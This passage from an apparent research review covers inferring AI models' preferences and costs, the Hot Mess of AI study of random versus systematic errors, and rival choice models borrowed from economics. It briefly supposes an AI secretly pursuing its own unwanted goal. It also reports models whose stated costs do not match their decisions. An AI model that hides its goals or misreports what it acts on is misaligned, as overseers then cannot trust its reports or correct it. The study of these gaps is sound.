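Suppose the loss is 1 for a false diagnosis (F), 4 for a missed disease (M) and 0.5 for deferring (D). If the probability of disease is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.2 for ruling out the disease and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. If D were 0.8, diagnosing would be best.

The researchers assumed that a model usually picks the action with the lowest expected penalty but sometimes errs, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e raised to minus its expected penalty. They then searched for the penalties that made the observed decisions most likely. As with fitted utilities, the absolute size of the penalties means little, so the researchers reported ratios, such as how many false alarms are as bad as one missed disease.

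They also asked the models to state their own cost ratios. The table shows how often each model's decision had the lowest cost under three sets of costs: those the model stated, those inferred from its decisions, and those inferred when the prompt also included the model's own probability.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
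| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions, but the stated costs still predicted the decisions poorly. The costs that GPT-5 stated at minimal reasoning predicted its decisions correctly less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. The models generally exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm. Asking about a particular patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help.

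A close match between a model's choices and the inferred costs doesn't always reveal much about its trade-offs either. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time. A near-zero cost for deferral fits that behaviour very well, but it would also fit a program that deferred without reading the patient's details.

The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with stable preferences. The probability added to the prompt came from the model itself, so a model that already held that belief would have learned nothing from seeing it. But the models became more decisive, as though the cost they assigned to deferring had risen. Their costs seem to depend on whether the prompt draws attention to the uncertainty, so a cost function inferred with one prompt may not describe the same model with another.

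Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use and inferred their costs again. The cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but some fell short and others overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning, in 25% with minimal reasoning, and most often for DeepSeek-R1.

Despite these problems, the inferred costs had some predictive value. The researchers used them to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if it fully adopted the requested costs, and the predictions correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs inferred after the instruction, but this is weaker evidence because those costs were inferred from the same decisions they were used to predict.

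The inferred costs could also contain some error if the reported probabilities are poor measures of what a model believes. In the earlier study, these models' decisions reflected information about patients that their reported probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues tried adding random noise to the probabilities and averaging five reports, and the ratios changed by no more than about 2.5%. Those checks cover random errors in the reports but not a consistent gap between the probabilities a model reports and those it uses.

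Someone deploying a diagnostic assistant should state in the prompt how bad they consider each outcome, then check whether the assistant's decisions reflect those judgments. Asking the assistant whether it has adopted them isn't enough.

### Systematic and random errors

A preference should push behaviour in a consistent direction. During a long task, however, an agent's behaviour may vary so much from one attempt to the next that no preference explains much of it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

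error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

For example, suppose an answer scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. If a model is wrong with probability q, its average squared error is q, its bias² is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. Error-incoherence is therefore 0 for a model that is always wrong, 0.5 for one that is wrong half the time, and 0.99 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. For a whole test, the researchers divided the total variance across all questions by the total error. They scored coding tasks this way, with a 0 or 1 for each automated check of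 the program. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic version, which gave similar results.

The study tested reasoning models that were current in summer 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

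Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than that question's median from those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were more random.

The effect of model size was less consistent. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they tended to be more random, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

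Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If half the error is random at first, then after averaging 32 answers, about 3% of the remaining error would be random. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average its attempts, so its random errors may build up.

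Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Do random errors say anything about goals?

Critics first objected to the name. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that makes hardly any errors can still have a very high score, and a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The measure also counts deliberate randomness as variance, although the best strategy in some games is to be unpredictable. One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested describing the measure more narrowly as the consistency of errors across samples. Error-incoherence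 doesn't test completeness, transitivity or the other axioms, so a high score doesn't conflict with the finding that large models' choices contain few cycles.

Critics also thought the study overstated the effect of size, since larger models' errors were less random, or no more random, in most comparisons between language models. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which describes the results better than the original paper's statement that larger models are "often" more incoherent.

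The finding that longer reasoning comes with more varied mistakes has held up better, but its cause is uncertain. A long argument may make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. In that case, longer attempts at the same question would produce more varied mistakes because of the question, even if reasoning for longer did not make the model less stable.

The most important objection is that errors on a benchmark mostly show what a model can't do. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a false belief about chemistry. The measure counts this as bias, the part of the error that the study associates with misalignment, although no unwanted goal is involved. A system with a dangerous goal could also answer every chemistry question correctly, because correct answers wouldn't conflict with that goal.

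The researchers replied that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would produce bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. They also argued that trends measured in simple settings are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments are. The measure would indeed classify such a system's errors as bias once it acted on its goal. But apart from the hypothetical questions about AI risk, the study's tasks gave a model little opportunity to reveal such a goal. And a trend in errors caused by limited ability needn't continue in errors caused by preferences.

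Hägele and colleagues also exclude from their forecast the bias that arises when developers reward the wrong thing during training. A more capable model will pursue that wrong objective more reliably, and the researchers expect this kind of error to dominate as the others shrink. Their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted.

The study does bear on whether a system can carry out its preferences. An agent may rank outcomes consistently and still fail to bring about the one it prefers because its actions vary too much over a long task. To find out whether preferences contribute to its failures, a tester would have to give the agent long tasks that it can usually complete, make success lead to outcomes at different points in its ranking, and check whether it fails more often when the outcome is one it ranks low. The tool-use experiment by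 Slama and colleagues was a test of this kind. Such tests need many attempts because of random errors. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 attempts for high-ranked outcomes and another 1,500 for low-ranked ones.

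## How the choice of model decides which findings are accepted

A language model often changes its answer when two options swap places. A researcher who assumes that the language model has one ranking plus random error will average over both orders, while one who assumes that it uses shortcuts to save effort may treat the change as the main result. They treat the same data differently because they start from different choice models, which are mathematical accounts of how a chooser gets from its options to its choice. Most researchers settle on a choice model before they collect any answers.

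### The precedent in economics

Economists have had this argument about people. Their default is the rational-actor model, in which people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, and behavioural economists call departures from it biases. In *We don’t have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (Works in Progress, 2022), the economist Jason Collins calls the 200 or more biases and effects on Wikipedia's list "200 deviations from the wrong model".

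Collins compares them to epicycles. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth couldn't explain why Jupiter sometimes seems to move backwards, so they added smaller circles to its path, and then further corrections. Their predictions were good enough to use for more than a thousand years. But once astronomers put the Sun at the centre and gave the planets elliptical orbits, many of the corrections became unnecessary.

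A long list of biases is also a poor guide to what people will do. Someone choosing a retirement plan might be loss averse, overconfident or too focused on the present. These biases can lead to different choices, so one of them will explain whatever the person does. Collins cites a study that tested 53 ways of getting people to go to the gym more often. Health experts and behavioural practitioners forecast the results, and their forecasts were unrelated to what happened.

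In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2018) objects instead that many of the biases don't exist. He thinks researchers tend to see systematic bias where there is only random error, or no error at all.

Random error can easily look systematic. Suppose a chooser values a gamble at its average payoff 80% of the time and otherwise names a random amount between $0 and $25. A 10% chance of $25 has an average payoff of $2.50, but the chooser's mean answer is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50. A 90% chance of $25 has an average payoff of $22.50, but the mean answer is $20.50. The chooser has no attitude to risk, but its random answers usually fall above $2.50 and below $22.50, so it seems to like risk when the chance of winning is small and dislike it when the chance is large, as prospect theory predicts.

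Gigerenzer also cites a 2016 review by Arkes and colleagues, which covered more than 100 studies of intransitive choices. None of the studies showed that a person could be turned into a money pump. He grants that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't prove there is none. Chadwick and colleagues have already found some evidence of such harm in language models, by building money pumps from the models' choices.

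Of the two critics, Collins would take a robust preference cycle as a clue to a better theory, while Gigerenzer would first ask whether noise had produced the cycle. A tester of AI systems has to check for noise and also consider what a robust cycle suggests about the theory.

### Reasons to keep a default

Collins ends by partly defending the rational-actor model. Evolution and computer scientists both favour efficient use of limited resources, so a better theory will probably keep some of the model's features. Tan and colleagues, who reject expected utility as a standard for AI, still describe rational choice theory as hugely successful. They also value utility functions for being compact. A list of every comparison someone has made would take far more space and give little guidance about a new choice.

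A shared default model makes results comparable, because a rate of preference cycles means the same thing for any system and any list of outcomes. It also makes violations visible. The common human switch between the $30 and $45 gambles is notable only because it violates the independence axiom.

Expected utility theory also covers more than any rival. It makes predictions about sure outcomes, lotteries, budgets, menus and effort, while prospect theory is mainly about risk. Collins reports that the economist Richard Thaler expects a growing variety of behavioural theories rather than a single replacement. Collins replies that a large enough collection has the same weakness as a long list of biases, because some theory in it will fit any result.

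Researchers can't infer preferences from choices without assuming something about how the two are related. Tan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that even favoring simple explanations doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. A person who pursues their goals imperfectly can make exactly the same choices as someone trying to frustrate their own goals.

The main danger in the usual default model, expected utility plus noise, is that a researcher can attribute anything the utilities don't explain to the noise. If the noise is unlimited, the model fits almost any result. It can be refuted only if the researcher says beforehand how much noise to expect and what kind.

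### How published studies sort their data

Mazeika and colleagues averaged answers over the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't be mistaken for a preference. They justified this partly by showing that the utility model then fit better. But averaging improves the fit whatever the habit means, so fit is a biased guide to which data to average away. Testers can still average, but they should report the share of pairs in which the order of the options decided the answer.

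The same study tested how AI systems value the future by offering them $1,000 now or a different sum in 1 to 60 months, and looking for the sum that made each delay acceptable. Its main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. This avoids interpreting a meaningless curve, but the results then describe only models that were already fairly coherent, and the number of excluded models is also a result about coherence.

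The researchers did compare two choice models for the remaining systems. Under exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, each extra month of delay reduces the value of money by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, earlier months reduce it by a larger proportion than later ones. For example, a chooser might take $1,000 now over $1,200 in a month, but $1,200 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12. The hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's answers and the exponential one didn't. If the researchers had fitted only the exponential curve, they might have recorded the mismatch as noise.

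Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers because ties would have prevented them from ranking the 16 values, but they published the rates of neutral answers, so readers can see how many answers were excluded.

One apparent finding also depended on which questions allowed neutral answers. For 16 of the models, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether more capable models had a closer match between their stated values and their choices in dilemmas. The correlation was 0.58 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, −0.20 when neither the abstract questions nor the dilemmas did, and −0.04 when both did. Only the first correlation was statistically significant. A researcher who used only that format could have reported that more capable models make choices closer to their stated values.

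Scoring only yes-or-no accuracy is practical because it gives a percentage that is easy to compare across studies and doesn't depend on estimating every frequency precisely. But it ignores the strength of a preference, so it can't support conclusions that depend on strength, such as exchange rates between lives.

In the value-ladder study by Ajayi and colleagues, the order of two models depended on the measure. GLM-4.5 Base came last in the strict test, and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning came first. However, knowing the step number significantly improved predictions on 99% of the ladders for GLM-4.5 Base and on 85% for Claude. By this second measure, the base model's choices respond to outcome quality on more ladders than Claude's do.

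Ajayi and colleagues also had to decide which ladders to use. They started with 510 outcomes and dropped whole categories that didn't suit the design, such as films and legal rights for AIs, which left 181. Further screening led to 146 ladders, and they used GPT-5.5's checks to select 100 of these. Some check was necessary because a model that "fails" on a ladder may be right if the ladder's steps are in the wrong order.

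But the judge, GPT-5.5, was also a language model, and three of the tested models, from the GPT-5.4 family, are closely related to it. The checks would remove ladders that are clear to people but confuse language models, which would make the models look more coherent. They also help explain why models ordered the steps within a ladder so well, since the researchers had kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 could order. Asking people to judge the 46 rejected ladders, and reporting results for those they accept, would show how much the selection affects the results.

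### Four accounts of the same results

Prospect theory and the mixture of rankings are two alternatives to expected utility with noise. Tan and colleagues recommend another, which they call resource rationality. It assumes that a chooser has limited computation and picks the way of deciding that gives the best results after a deduction for the computation used.

If carefully comparing two options would raise the expected utility of the choice by 0.1 but take time and effort worth 0.2, the chooser does better to take the first option without comparing them. Limited computation can also explain some misjudgements of probability. A chooser that can consider only a few possible outcomes should consider extreme ones more often than they occur, because missing one could lead to a much worse decision. Its probability estimates will be biased, but its decisions will be better than if it sampled outcomes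 in proportion to their probability.

The table shows how a researcher using each account would classify five results.

| Result | Expected utility with noise | Prospect theory | Mixture of rankings | Limited computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order effects | Noise that cancels over both orders | Not covered | Noise, unless the order changes which ranking applies | A shortcut for close choices |
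| Cycles | Noise if rare, a violation if the true majorities form a cycle | The same, if each option has one fixed value | The expected result of adding up consistent rankings | A side effect of comparing options on a few features at a time |
| Risk aversion | A preference, shown by a curved utility function | Curved values, distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses | An average of cautious and bold rankings | Possibly a mistake in valuing a complicated option |
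| Role changes | Noise if pooled, separate preferences if the role is part of the outcome | A new reference point, or not covered | A change in how often each ranking applies | A cue about what to think through |
| No response to incentives | A violation, or a sign that the system doesn't value the outcome | The same | Not covered, because a ranking doesn't determine effort | A failure to connect the incentive with the task |

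Evidence against the default model doesn't automatically support a particular alternative. Chawla and colleagues list three ways in which consistent preferences could produce cycles. The chooser may compare options on several dimensions, its errors may be correlated across options, or the data may combine several rankings. They modelled only the last and acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from correlated errors.

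Limited computation can explain almost any mistake, so the explanation needs an independent test. If a system uses a shortcut to save thinking, it should use it less often when it thinks for longer. The evidence is mixed. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the order of the options hardly affected reasoning models. But in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, four of the smaller models had a larger position bias when they could reason first.

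The account better explains some failures to respond to incentives. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six language models on questions with a stated reward for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong one, and allowed them to refuse. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and refusing scores zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Telling the models the reward and penalty improved their scores when the penalty for mistakes was high but not when it was low. According to the study, the task combines at least three skills, so a model that ignores an incentive may value the reward but be unable to work out how to respond. A tester could check this by asking separately for the model's confidence and for the best decision at that level of confidence.

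Choices about risk that look erratic under one choice model can be predictable under another. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that prospect theory could not reliably describe the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, and suggests that a poor fit may reveal unstable or inconsistent decisions. But Wang and colleagues used a different function and predicted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's held-out choices very well. The two studies addressed different questions, so both results may be correct.

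### When an average describes neither role

Suppose a language model picks X over Y 90% of the time in one role and 20% of the time in another. If half the questions use each role, it picks X in 55% of answers. A researcher who fits one utility function to all the answers will report a weak preference for X.

That report doesn't describe the two roles well together. Always predicting X would be right 90% of the time in the first role and 20% in the second, or 55% overall. Predicting X in the first role and Y in the second would be right 85% of the time overall. The table compares predicted probabilities using the log-likelihood score from earlier, where lower is better and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.69.

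| Prediction | First role | Second role | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% in both roles | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 90% in the first role, 20% in the second | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The pooled prediction is hardly better than a coin toss on average, and in the second role it is worse than one. The usual check could miss this if the held-out answers come from the same equal mix of roles. The model will then pick X about 55% of the time again, and yes-or-no scoring will count the prediction of X as correct.

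The weak preference also depends on how often the researcher used each role. If three quarters of the questions used the first role, the model would pick X 72.5% of the time and seem to clearly prefer it. If only a quarter did, the model would pick X 37.5% of the time and seem to prefer Y.

Fitting separate utilities to each role predicts choices in these two roles but not in a third, whereas a mixture can predict choices in a third. Suppose the AI system has two rankings and follows one of them exactly in each answer. One ranking puts X above Y and V above W, and the other reverses both pairs. If the system picks X over Y 60% of the time in some role, it should also pick V over W 60% of the time in that role. If it picks V only 20% of the time, these two rankings aren't enough to explain its choices.

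### An experiment on which the accounts disagree

People who avoid a gamble may dislike the risk or have trouble working out what the gamble is worth. Oprea (2024) devised an experiment to separate these explanations in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*. Participants saw sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Both versions call for similar arithmetic, but the mirror involves no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

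People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. Those who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their average payoff. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of valuing lotteries.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that 75% of the participants made an error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly, but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. The researchers therefore attribute the original result to confusion.

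In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. He also showed that, among participants who answered every question correctly, the pattern remains in the mean valuation and disappears only in the median. About three quarters of the misvaluations were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

The chooser that answers at random 20% of the time has a median answer equal to the average payoff, but its mean answer is too high for small chances and too low for large ones. Most of its errors are also in the direction prospect theory predicts. For example, a 10% chance of $25 pays $2.50 on average, and 90% of random answers between $0 and $25 are above that. People who answer carelessly about mirrors probably answer carelessly about lotteries too, which would produce a correlation between the two. Oprea's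 data are good evidence that people make mistakes even without risk, but weaker evidence that those mistakes follow a systematic rule.

A tester could give language models the same two versions, the lottery and the mirror, and vary how long the models reason. Expected utility and prospect theory both allow caution about the lottery but not about the mirror. If limited computation is the cause, a model should make similar errors on both versions, and the errors should shrink as it reasons for longer. The tester should also ask the model to explain how it would be paid, and decide beforehand how to treat its answers if the explanation is wrong.

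### A procedure for comparing choice models

1. Fix the exclusions in advance. Write down how to treat refusals, neutral answers, failed comprehension checks and faulty questions before collecting any choices, along with the measure that will decide the result. Keep the excluded data and repeat the analysis with them included.
2. Fit at least two rival choice models, such as one ranking with noise and a mixture of rankings, and give them similar freedom to vary.
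3. Compare them on held-out choices from new contexts. Leave out an entire role, wording or subject, because leaving out random answers tests only the contexts already used in the fitting.
4. Find a question on which the rivals make different predictions, and run that experiment.
5. Report the result under each choice model, with its score on the held-out choices.

Choice models should be compared with equal flexibility, because a more flexible model can win for reasons unrelated to its theory. Marks and Vollberg tested a choice model based on how gains and losses would feel to each simulated participant. For Kimi K2.5, in one condition, it clearly beat utility models that used the same parameters for every participant, but it didn't beat prospect theory fitted to each participant separately. Its advantage may therefore have come from allowing participants to differ rather than from including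 feelings.

It also helps to know how predictable the choices are. Ge and colleagues mention neural networks, which are harder to interpret, as an alternative to prospect theory. A tester could train one on the same choices and use its score as a rough estimate of the best score any model could reach. If expected utility predicts 80% of held-out choices and the network predicts 82%, there is probably little left to explain. If the network predicts 95%, much of what looked like noise follows a pattern that expected utility misses.

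For the system with two roles, the report could state that a single ranking gives a weak preference for X and predicts choices about as well as a coin toss. It could add that separate rankings give a strong preference for X in the first role and for Y in the second, and predict choices much better. It should also give the share of questions asked in each role. Someone deploying the system in the second role would then know to expect Y.
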